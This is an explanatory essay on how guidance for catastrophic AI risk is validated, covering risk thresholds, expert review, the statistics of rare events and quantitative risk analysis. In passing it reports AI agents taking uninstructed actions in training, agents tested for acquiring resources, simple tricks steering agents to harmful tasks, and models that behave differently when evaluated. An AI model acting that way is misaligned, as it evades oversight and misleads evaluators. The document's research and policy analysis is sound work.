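# How Guidance on Catastrophic AI Risk Is Validated: Expert Review, Consultation, Pilots and Elicitation

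## What is catastrophic-risk guidance for AI, and what would it mean to validate it?

Catastrophic-risk guidance for AI consists of written instructions or recommendations for identifying, assessing and reducing the risk that AI will cause very large, society-wide harm. Governments, standards bodies, university researchers and AI companies write it, and most of it is voluntary. For example, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists "Set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks" among the minimum steps for developers of leading AI models. A risk-tolerance threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which a company will not build or release a system.

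Few people would object to that advice, but it is harder to say how anyone could know it is good. Validation means gathering evidence that guidance does what it is meant to do. Some of that evidence concerns usability, meaning whether the intended users can understand the guidance, carry it out at reasonable cost, and document that they did. The rest concerns effectiveness, meaning whether following the guidance lowers the probability or severity of the harm. Effectiveness is much harder to show because such events have occurred rarely or never.

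### The main documents

The most general document is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (setting policies, responsibilities and culture), "map" (finding a system's risks in its context), "measure" (assessing and tracking those risks) and "manage" (deciding which to reduce, avoid or accept). The framework is for organisations of every size and sector, and it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It does, however, recommend that development and deployment stop where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them.

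A "profile" adapts that framework to a particular setting. The Berkeley profile, the source of the instruction above, adapts it to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for a wide range of tasks. Under its fuller guidance, thresholds may be numerical, qualitative or both, and should reflect both what society regards as unacceptable and how much risk the company is willing to take. Developers of the most advanced models should consider leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. As an example of a threshold, Barrett and colleagues suggest ruling out AI agents that can cause physical or psychological harm and have a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways the developer cannot adequately prevent or detect.

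The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to law. Model providers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they manage large-scale risks. The European Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026. The risks they must address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

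Companies also write guidance for their own staff. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve providers with such a policy, and says the policy should justify how the company's practices keep risk at an acceptable level. These frameworks typically contain thresholds for capability and risk, mitigation measures, commitments to pause, and governance arrangements. The framework is also where the company acts on an instruction like the one from Berkeley and sets its own limits.

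Newer government guidance deals with incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices concerning AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises one of them as assessing the risks before a training run, and starting or resuming only when leadership is satisfied. This is also a threshold, but it depends on leadership's judgement.

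### How large is "catastrophic"?

A threshold against catastrophic outcomes needs a definition of catastrophe, and the published definitions lie several orders of magnitude apart.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, a 2022 paper by Barrett, Hendrycks and other Berkeley researchers, uses a five-step impact scale from NIST SP 800-30, a guide to risk assessment for information systems. The scale runs from "very low" to "very high". An event rates "high" if it could have a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation, individuals or society as a whole. Major financial loss, loss of life or an organisation's inability to perform one of its primary functions is enough. "Very high" means several such effects at once. The paper adds factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, such as simultaneous failures of many critical services, but sets no minimum death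 toll or financial loss.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate risks on a scale with very different anchors. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than USD 100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The level below it, "severe", covered up to a million deaths but only USD 100 million to USD 10 billion in losses, so a loss of USD 50 billion fits neither level. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a higher threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

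An AI-assisted attack on a water system that kills 300 people would count as severe or catastrophic on the SP 800-30 scale. It would fall one level below the top of the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the same level as events a thousand times as deadly. A financial collapse that costs USD 150 billion and kills nobody would be catastrophic on their scale, but it would meet the last definition only if it also disrupted the global order.

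Even within one scale, the anchors may not be equally severe. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in, one of their examples of an intangible catastrophe, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes in the anchors could move a risk across the 10% probability line they use for comparison.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what evidence is possible. Accidents that kill a few people happen often enough to count, so researchers could in principle compare their frequency with and without a safety practice. But a practice that prevents these accidents won't necessarily prevent an event that kills a million people, which may have different causes.

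### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls guidance "validated" may mean that it is clear, that its users can carry it out, that they do follow it, or that following it reduces risk. Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others.

Even finished guidance can be unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist to help providers interpret a single commitment in the Code, on who inside a company answers for risk. According to the report, the measure that most needs clarification requires providers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Similarly, the longer version of the Berkeley instruction concerns risks with a "substantial probability" of a catastrophic outcome, which a reader could take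 to mean one in ten or one in a million.

A company may understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out. To set a numerical risk threshold and stay below it, for example, the company needs a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. NIST concedes that until the difficulties of specifying risk tolerance are resolved, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' frontier safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Companies may be unable to set such thresholds, or unwilling to.

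In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues wanted each recommendation to be measurable "or at least documentable", so that an auditor could confirm that a company had performed a step even where nobody could yet measure the probability or consequences of the risk. This is a reasonable standard for usability, but a complete and honest set of documents can still leave the size of the risk unknown.

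Checking whether companies follow guidance is a job for auditors and regulators. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and that outsiders cannot easily compare those criteria. If so, a regulator could confirm that a company had respected its own threshold without learning much about whether that threshold was strict. There are few outside checks on frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is partly because the frameworks are new, public information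 is scarce and there are no standardised audits.

The remaining claim to validate is that following the guidance reduces risk. NIST wrote in *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) that evaluations of effectiveness "will be part of future NIST activities". It listed nine benefits users could expect, including better processes, explicit procedures for go/no-go decisions, and more sharing of information. All nine concern how an organisation works and what it knows. They might well lead to fewer disasters, but a company could gain all nine and still release a dangerous model. NIST has also planned case studies covering effectiveness, cost and time. The International AI Safety Report describes the effectiveness of companies' own frameworks as uncertain.

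Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A threshold may be clear, workable and faithfully observed but far too high, or it may be set at the right level in a document that nobody reads. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes a related distinction among the field's unsolved problems. Some reflect a lack of scientific consensus, some a poor fit between AI safety practice and established risk management, and some poor implementation of what experts already agree on. Better enforcement would help with poor implementation, but not with a threshold that rests on unsettled science.

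### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two ideas long used in designing tests and questionnaires, also apply to guidance. Reliability here means the degree to which different users reach the same result when they apply the same guidance to the same case. (NIST's framework uses the word instead for a system's ability to keep performing as required.) Validity is the degree to which the result is right for its purpose.

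To test the reliability of guidance, two teams could each use it to sort the same 100 risk scenarios for one model into acceptable and unacceptable. If each team marks 10 as unacceptable and five scenarios are on both lists, the teams agree on 90 cases out of 100. However, two teams sorting at random in those proportions would agree on about 82, and each team has missed half of what the other flagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Raw agreement therefore overstates the reliability of any guidance meant to pick out a few grave cases among many harmless ones.

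The Berkeley instruction permits both numerical and qualitative thresholds and does not quantify "substantial", so two competent teams could easily set different thresholds. Some of that variation is legitimate, since companies build different systems for different uses. Disagreement about the same model in the same setting is harder to excuse. Agreement alone would not prove much either, because both teams might adopt the same bad threshold.

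Face validity, one of several kinds of validity, means that guidance looks sound to an informed reader. The instruction to set thresholds has high face validity, and engineers in other fields commonly use safety margins like those the profile recommends. Face validity is weak evidence, since plausible advice can be wrong.

Guidance has content validity if it covers everything it should. One can check this by comparing a company's thresholds with a list of the relevant dangers. The Berkeley profile lists six groups of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm: correlated bias, damage to social trust or democratic processes, correlated technical failures, high-impact misuse such as weapons development, harmful manipulation or deception, and loss of control. A company with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for loss of control would have a gap, even if the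 thresholds it had were well set. Such gaps appear to be common, as existing frontier safety frameworks tend to address only some kinds of risk.

Predictive validity means that judgements made under the guidance match what happens later. If a threshold has predictive validity, systems above it should cause more serious harm than systems below it. But if a company obeys an instruction not to release systems above the threshold, nobody observes what those systems would have done. Even a threshold with predictive validity might not make the guidance effective, because the safeguards a company adds once a system crosses it might do nothing to reduce harm.

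### Guidance, risk estimates and individual models

Two other activities are also called validation. One is checking whether a risk estimate is accurate. For example, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave, on average, a 21.5% probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduced further AI-specific mitigations. The study describes such numbers as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The validity of risk estimates is unsettled in other industries too. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) observe that several industries use numerical risk analysis widely, but that there is much less research on whether it is valid. Guidance can still be sound when an estimate is inaccurate. If a company would halt a project at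 either a 2% or a 20% risk, a tenfold error would not change what it does. Even an accurate estimate does not show which instruction would reduce the risk.

The other activity is showing that one model is safe. Evaluators test whether a model stays within certain limits, but they take the limits as given, so a pass doesn't show whether the limits are in the right place. A company may also release a harmless model after ignoring all guidance, or a harmful one after following every step.

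The methods for testing guidance itself are more relevant to some of the four claims than to others. In the table, retrospective application means that outsiders apply guidance to an existing model or company, usually using public documents. A pilot is a trial by the intended users before the guidance becomes final or binding. Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting judgements, often probabilities, where data are lacking. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not.

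| Method | Is it clear? | Can users carry it out? | Do they follow it? | Does following it reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Yes | Partly, as opinion | No | Opinion only |
| Public consultation | Yes | Partly, from users' own accounts | No | Opinion only |
| Retrospective application | Yes | Partly | As far as public documents show | No |
| Pilots and exercises | Yes | Yes | Only during the trial | Indirectly, in simulated events |
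| Expert elicitation | No | No | No | Estimates, as good as the experts |
| Study of incidents and near misses | Partly | Partly | Yes, after the event | Partly, case by case |

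## Why can years without a catastrophe not show that guidance works?

The most direct evidence that guidance reduces risk would be a track record of companies following it without a catastrophe. But to be convincing, that record would have to be far longer than any that companies could build up in practice.

### How much a quiet record rules out

Suppose that a company following some piece of guidance has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. A long quiet run would be unlikely if p were high, so it counts against high values. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that they can't reject satisfies

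(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". After 300 years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such years.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no trial patient experienced. A drug company can enrol 3,000 patients at once, but the twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* would need 250 years to accumulate 3,000 company-years (a company-year is one company operating for one year).

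Adding up company-years can also make a record look better than it is. Ten years without a catastrophe at twelve companies make 120 company-years, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% a year for each company. But if all twelve ran that risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be about 26% a year. Treating the whole industry as one unit with ten years without a catastrophe gives the same 26% bound.

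The 95% means that a rate above the bound would produce such a quiet record less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, lists this kind of reversal among the basic errors in industrial risk analysis.

Alvin Weinberg, for example, used the operating record of the world's light-water nuclear reactors to assess the risk of a core melt in *Science and Its Limits*, a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986). The reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt since the Three Mile Island accident. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no melts in that time would be 0.999^1,500, or 22%. Weinberg could therefore reject a rate that high with only 78% confidence.

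*Science and Its Limits* adds that, with 500 reactors running, a clean record until 2000 would give 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 3,000. This is about right, since the rule of three requires 9,000 reactor-years and fourteen more years at 500 reactors would have brought the total to 8,500. But Weinberg also gives 95% confidence for the weaker claim that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, where the same formula gives about 99%.

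Weinberg concluded that "time, so to speak, annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen. That is reasonable for core melts, given hundreds of broadly similar reactors running for decades, but waiting is far too slow for the rarest accidents. The worst accident in the US government's 1975 reactor safety study, with 3,300 early deaths, had an estimated probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. By the rule of three, 500 reactors would have to run for six million years without such an accident to confirm that figure.

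### Detecting an improvement

Catastrophes might have been rare even without the guidance, so a low rate doesn't show that the guidance works. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare companies that follow the guidance with companies that don't.

Suppose the yearly rate is 1% without the guidance and 0.5% with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% "power"), and they accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists. The standard approximation for the number of company-years in each group is

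n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With 0.01 and 0.005, n is about 4,700. The researchers should expect about 47 catastrophes in the group without guidance and 23 or 24 in the other. A lower rate would not reduce the number of catastrophes they need, which stays at about 70. It would only make them wait longer.

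| What the record should show | Company-years | Time with twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1% a year | 300, all quiet | 25 years |
| Rate below 0.1% a year | 3,000, all quiet | 250 years |
| Guidance halves a rate of 1% | 9,400 in two groups | about 780 years |
| Guidance halves a rate of 0.1% | 94,000 in two groups | about 7,800 years |

One could object that these conventional standards are too strict, and that weaker evidence should still shift opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the shift. Suppose someone starts at even odds between two hypotheses, that a company's yearly risk is 0.1% and that it is 1%. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.999^10, or 0.990, under the lower risk, and 0.99^10, or 0.904, under the higher one. The probability of the lower risk becomes

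0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904) = 0.52

So a decade without a catastrophe raises this person's probability of the lower risk from 50% to about 52%. Reaching 95% would take about 325 years without a catastrophe. But a single year with a catastrophe would cut the probability from 50% to 9%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations all assume that the risk stays constant. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) describes the crew of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, who hoped that the well and its blowout preventer would not fail on their watch because neither had yet failed catastrophically, but both did. Paté-Cornell also notes that a country's stable past may be a poor guide to its risk of revolution.

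AI is an extreme case because companies replace their leading models within months, and the new models can do things the old ones could not. A decade without a catastrophe from weak models is therefore mostly evidence about those models. If only the last six months' models resemble the next ones, twelve companies give six relevant company-years. With no catastrophe in that time, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is about 39% a year for each company. The guidance also changes, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that companies revise their safety frameworks without publishing logs of the changes, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision reflects learning or a weaker policy.

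Company-years are also not independent. AI companies use similar training methods and face some of the same attackers, so a flaw in one company's safeguards may exist at several others. Reactors can also fail together, as in 2011, when a single tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test runs are not independent. Under the most cautious assumptions, a very long run without failures can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low, because such a run also fits the theory that every test was in effect a repeat of the first. This effect disappears if the assessor thinks the software might be perfect, which is more plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system than for a large AI model.

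Even thousands of years of data might mislead, because companies choose whether to follow guidance. Those that do may already be more cautious, and would have had fewer accidents even without it. They may also build the most capable models and so run the greatest risks, in which case useful guidance could look harmful. Medical researchers deal with this problem by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can assign safety policies to AI companies that way. It is also hard to tell which companies follow the guidance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the practical impact of frontier safety frameworks depends on how fully companies implement them, so a published policy doesn't prove that a company follows it.

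A civilisation-scale catastrophe would also affect every company. If one company's safeguards prevent it, competitors and their customers benefit too, and if the safeguards fail, everyone suffers. This shared outcome hides the difference between the groups. Researchers would like to compare this world with one in which nobody had written the guidance, but they can observe only this one.

Waiting for failures is also a poor way to test guidance when a single failure may be intolerable. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper by members of the Society for Risk Analysis, suggests that under very deep uncertainty one can learn by "well-designed and analysed trial and error". This is sensible when the errors are small enough to recover from, such as a model deleting a customer's files, but not when an error could kill a million people.

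Finally, a record that shows no incidents may be incomplete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises medical reviewers, says that anyone who reads "zero events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but they might not notice the events leading up to it. If attackers stole a dangerous model and waited two years to use it, those years could seem free of incidents until the attack.

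### Can tests or standards replace years?

Evaluators might count test runs instead of years, since they can run an AI system thousands of times in a week. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what a test record can prove when the AI never succeeds. The tests check whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators divide the task into steps and start the agent several times at each one.

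Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these forty failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 tries at individual steps. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, the same evidence supports that 1% limit for only ten tries. Evaluators who don't know which case applies could overstate the number of tries their evidence covers by a factor of more than fifteen.

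Both results also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't check. This assumption is doubtful for some current models, which can tell evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the office of the report's chair. Even a sound result would be evidence about one agent, not about the guidance its developer followed.

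Aviation has a more promising approach, and it does concern guidance. Software standards for airliners aim at software so good that neither testing nor years of service will reveal a dangerous fault. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, conclude that nobody can evaluate such standards by counting a drop in failures. They propose to ask instead how confident a regulator can be that software which met the standard contains no dangerous faults at all. If q is that probability, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, the probability of n flights without failure is

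q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n

The first term does not shrink as flights accumulate. If q is 99%, the chance that the software never fails is at least 99%, even over hundreds of millions of flights. Failure-free test flights provide some protection in case the software is faulty. At the start, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when the fleet is small, rather than in the aircraft's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next period, with a larger fleet.

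Rushby and his co-authors present this as an untested theory of how certification works. They propose, among other experiments, asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. Releasing an AI model to gradually larger groups of users follows a similar logic. But the scheme depends on q being high and on the product staying the same while its record grows. Following today's AI guidance doesn't justify anything near 99% confidence that a model lacks dangerous behaviour, and developers usually replace a model before it has a long record.

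### The dispute over quantitative risk analysis

Engineers in other industries also face accidents too rare for past counts to show the risk, and many of them calculate it instead. In quantitative risk analysis, analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. If such calculations were reliable, one could evaluate guidance by comparing the calculated risk with and without it, rather than waiting to see whether accidents happen.

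It is hard to know whether the calculation is right. Goerlandt and colleagues, who noted the shortage of research on this question, discuss several practical checks. Analysts can compare the result with operating experience or with a parallel analysis of the same installation, or ask other experts to review it. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, which examined papers that the journal *Safety Science* published from 2010 to 2019, found no link between how often researchers considered validation and their industry, country or type of model, so the neglect of validation does not seem confined to one part of the field.

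Operating experience does little to show whether a predicted rate of rare accidents is correct. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of a plant where analysts predict one accident in a million years. Forty years without an accident, the plant's whole working life, would be negligible evidence that they were right. If the true rate were one in 1,000 years, a thousand times higher than predicted, the plant would still have a 96% chance of running for forty years without an accident. *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* (Pasman and Rogers) calls experimental validation of such risks "virtually impossible".

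Parallel analyses have been done, with discouraging results. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams analysed the same plants from the same source data, each choosing its own methods. Their estimates of how likely the same event was often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and in some cases by a factor of a million. Yet decisions may depend on small margins. If the limit for an aircraft system is one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8 per million, the system breaches the limit if the true rate is more than 25% above the estimate.

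Aven and Heide set out criteria for judging such analyses in 2009. As Rae and colleagues summarise them, reliability again means that different teams get similar results, but an analysis can be valid in more than one sense. The most demanding sense requires the numbers to be accurate compared with the true risk, which Aven and Heide concluded is unlikely in practice. A more modest sense requires the probabilities to adequately describe the analyst's own uncertainty. An estimate of "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000" may be valid in this sense but give a decision-maker very little useful information.

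A later book, *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), applied criteria of reliability and validity to accident data, the siting of a gas plant and the design of a safety system. It found that analyses do not generally meet these criteria, although some do under certain conditions, depending on what the analysis is for. *On the validation of risk analysis*, a reply to Aven and Heide, argues that for rare and severe accidents the key to validation is the expert's mental model of the system. Aven and colleagues similarly treat risk analysis as a description of what people know and don't know, rather than a way to predict accurately. This view is easier to defend, but it rules out accurately calculating the risk with and without guidance, which would have shown whether the guidance works.

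Rae, Alexander and McDermid reject the claim that the total risk figure from a quantitative analysis is accurate enough to support correct decisions. They find no evidence for or against the claim that quantitative analysis makes systems safer than cheaper, non-numerical methods do. They accept that it probably has some benefit, but consider this a weak defence of an elaborate and expensive technique.

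Their own contribution is a catalogue of flaws, ordered by how badly each can undermine an analysis. At the lowest level, the record is too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct what the analysts did. At the next, errors are much larger than the uncertainty the analysts set out to study. Examples are ignoring human error or natural disasters, assuming without grounds that safeguards will work, and getting results that match the required target suspiciously well. A reviewer can look for these flaws without waiting for an accident, so a similar catalogue could also be useful for AI risk assessments. An analysis with none of these flaws could still be wrong.

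### The reply that wrong numbers can still help

Defenders of quantitative analysis reply, with good reason, that it helps people rank dangers, communicate, combine knowledge from several disciplines and see where they need more research. Rae and colleagues attribute this argument to Apostolakis, who in 2004 defended the method but not its total risk figures. Paté-Cornell adds that verbal judgements such as "small" don't allow a rational comparison of risks and generally miss dependencies between failures.

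Suppose an AI developer relies on two automated monitors, each of which misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions. But if the second monitor misses 10% of the actions that the first one missed, perhaps because the developer trained both on similar data, both will miss 1 in 1,000. The developer may doubt all of these numbers and still learn that it should make the monitors less alike, which is a better decision even if no catastrophe occurs.

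The reply is plausible, but it is a claim about effects and needs its own evidence. Miller, a consultant who had built and used these models for ten years, decided to stop using them because they "had not produced any safety insights" and only quantified what engineers already understood. He describes installations where designers replaced flanges with welded joints to lower the calculated risk. He thought this made little sense because flanges make safety-critical equipment easier to isolate, inspect and maintain. If he is right, the calculation led to a worse decision. Miller reports that the reasoned written arguments he used instead were universally successful, but he had no control group either.

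Testing whether a method works requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it. Rae and colleagues ask for a measure of a method's benefit and cost relative to other safety activities, and for controlled conditions that separate the value of the method from the skill of the person using it. One measure they cite is the number of distinct chains of causes that a team identifies. For AI guidance, researchers could give several teams the same description of a model and its safeguards, and randomly assign half of them to follow the guidance. Independent reviewers could then count the real hazards each team found and judge whether its decisions addressed them. Such a trial is affordable and doesn't require an accident to happen. Its results would still be incomplete evidence, because a team could find twenty minor hazards and miss the one that leads to a catastrophe.

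Companies could help narrow that gap by recording how their safeguards fare in use, but few appear to keep such records in a suitable form. In an update on risk management, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their AI practices. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The update also cites research showing that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documents.

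## What do experts judge when they review draft guidance?

Guidance writers can't wait decades for evidence from accidents, so they often ask experts to read a draft before publishing it. What they learn depends on what they ask. The 2022 Berkeley guidance on high-consequence AI risks is a useful case because its criteria for good guidance and its form for reviewers were both published.

### Ten criteria

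Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke wrote that guidance hoping NIST would include it in the first version of its AI framework. To decide which topics were ready, they chose ten criteria, based partly on comments that companies and public-interest groups had sent to NIST. They would recommend a topic for a "roadmap" of later work if they could not draft guidance on it that met all ten.

Six of the criteria concern how the guidance would work in use:

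- It should be actionable and clear, which includes not imposing unreasonable costs or holding back beneficial uses of AI.
- It should fit into enterprise risk management, the system through which a business or agency handles all its risks together.
- It should be usable at the key stages of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning.
- It should be compatible with standards and regulations, such as those of NIST and the international standards body ISO, and the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft.
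- Its results should be measurable, or users should at least be able to document that they followed it.
- It should have a low downside, meaning that people could use it appropriately for the next ten years and were unlikely to misuse it in ways that did more harm than good.

The other four concern drafting and acceptance. The guidance should rest on established practices and citable sources that outside reviewers, such as the National Academies, would probably accept. It should be small enough to draft with little help and review quickly. It should be modular, so that a bad part can be removed without damaging the rest. And it should help NIST carry out its legal mandate.

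These are sensible requirements, but guidance could meet all of them without lowering any risk. For example, an instruction could require a one-hour meeting about catastrophic risk before every release, with the minutes filed. It would be clear, cheap, modular, easy to document and almost certainly harmless, but it might change nothing. The requirement to use established practices comes closest to a test of effectiveness, since some of those practices may have a good record elsewhere, but a practice can be established without anyone having evaluated it.

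The criteria also influenced which dangers the guidance covered. Barrett and colleagues set aside methods for checking whether an AI system's objectives match its designers' intentions, and for assessing whether a system could repeatedly improve itself. They thought guidance on both could be valuable but might need more research first. Both matter a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of AI. A draft can therefore score well on usability partly because it leaves out the hardest problems.

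### Eleven questions for reviewers

Barrett and colleagues circulated early drafts privately and asked reviewers and test users to check them against the criteria. They also posted the paper publicly and invited comments. Their form had eleven items. Reviewers had to answer the multiple-choice questions but could leave the free-text ones blank.

| Item | What reviewers had to judge or provide | Answers offered | What it concerns |
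|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the draft is clear and actionable enough to use with NIST's framework | Yes; no; don't know | Usability |
| 2 | What would improve it most | Flowcharts or diagrams; worked examples; something else | Usability |
| 3 | What else would improve it | Free text | Open |
| 4 | Whether it fits typical enterprise risk management | Yes; no; don't know | Usability |
| 5 | Whether it fits relevant standards or regulations | Yes; no; don't know | Usability |
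| 6 | Whether it suits each stage of an AI system's life | Yes; no; don't know | Usability |
| 7 | Whether it gives testable indicators of trustworthiness, or at least lets users document their process | Indicators; documentation; neither; don't know | Mostly usability |
| 8 | Whether publishing it has a low downside | Yes; no; don't know | Harm from the guidance itself |
| 9 | Whether it meets its stated objectives well enough to be a "minimum viable product" | Yes; no; don't know | Overall adequacy |
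| 10 | What it needs, if it lacks something critical | Free text | Open |
| 11 | Email address | Free text | Follow-up |

The form covers only the six criteria about use. For the other four, the paper relies on its own preliminary analysis. This split is reasonable, because writers are poor judges of whether their own writing is clear. But the form has no question about cost, although the paper counts reasonable cost as part of being actionable.

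No item covers whether following the guidance would reduce risk. Item 9 comes closest, but it covers whether the draft meets the stated objective, which was to produce small, simple pieces of actionable guidance on catastrophic risk. A "yes" therefore means that the reviewer considers the draft good enough as a document. A reviewer who thought the advice was clear and compatible but useless could have said so only in the free-text boxes.

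Item 8 also combines three questions: whether users might misapply the guidance, whether publishing it could give dangerous information to the wrong people, and whether it would still suit the AI systems of the next ten years. A reviewer who was confident about the first two but not the third had no good answer, and the authors could not have told from a "no" which was the problem. The ten-year question also required forecasting a fast-changing field. Barrett and colleagues chose ten years because they assumed users would update their guidance about that often, though they noted that NIST revised its Cybersecurity Framework after four.

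The paper reproduces the questions and thanks 23 people by name for feedback, but it has no section reporting the answers. It also doesn't give the number of reviewers or describe what the test users did. The comments may have improved the draft a great deal, but an outsider can't tell whether two reviewers or twenty thought the guidance was too vague to use.

### From the 2022 guidance to the Berkeley profile

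One of the topics on the 2022 roadmap was a profile for general-purpose AI, and the Berkeley team went on to write it. They took ideas from the literature and from specialists, held virtual workshops and interviews, and posted drafts for anyone to comment on. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, credit feedback from more than 100 people in industry, government, academia and civil society. (The team also tried out the profile on four existing models, using public information.)

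This review was much broader than the one in 2022, but the two groups of reviewers overlapped. At least 14 of the 23 people thanked in the 2022 paper are also thanked in version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025. People who know the earlier work can see whether a revision has fixed its faults, but they are less likely than newcomers to question its basic approach.

In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues expand the six criteria from the reviewer form to seven by splitting "low downside" into resistance to misuse and a useful life of ten years, but they still do not include effectiveness.

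Topics that failed the criteria again went onto a roadmap. Repeated self-improvement and objectives that don't match designers' intentions, both set aside in 2022, were still on it in 2025. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, were on it too. Barrett and colleagues cited evidence that people could build malicious agents from openly available models, and that simple tricks could get agents to carry out harmful tasks. But the technology was young, and Anthropic had described its own model's ability to operate a computer as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The team concluded that it didn't know enough about agents in practice to give much actionable guidance, and advised developers to be very cautious.

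As intended, the criteria stopped the team from inventing detailed instructions without a basis. But they also meant that the profile contained little that was useful to developers of agents, just as agents were becoming widespread.

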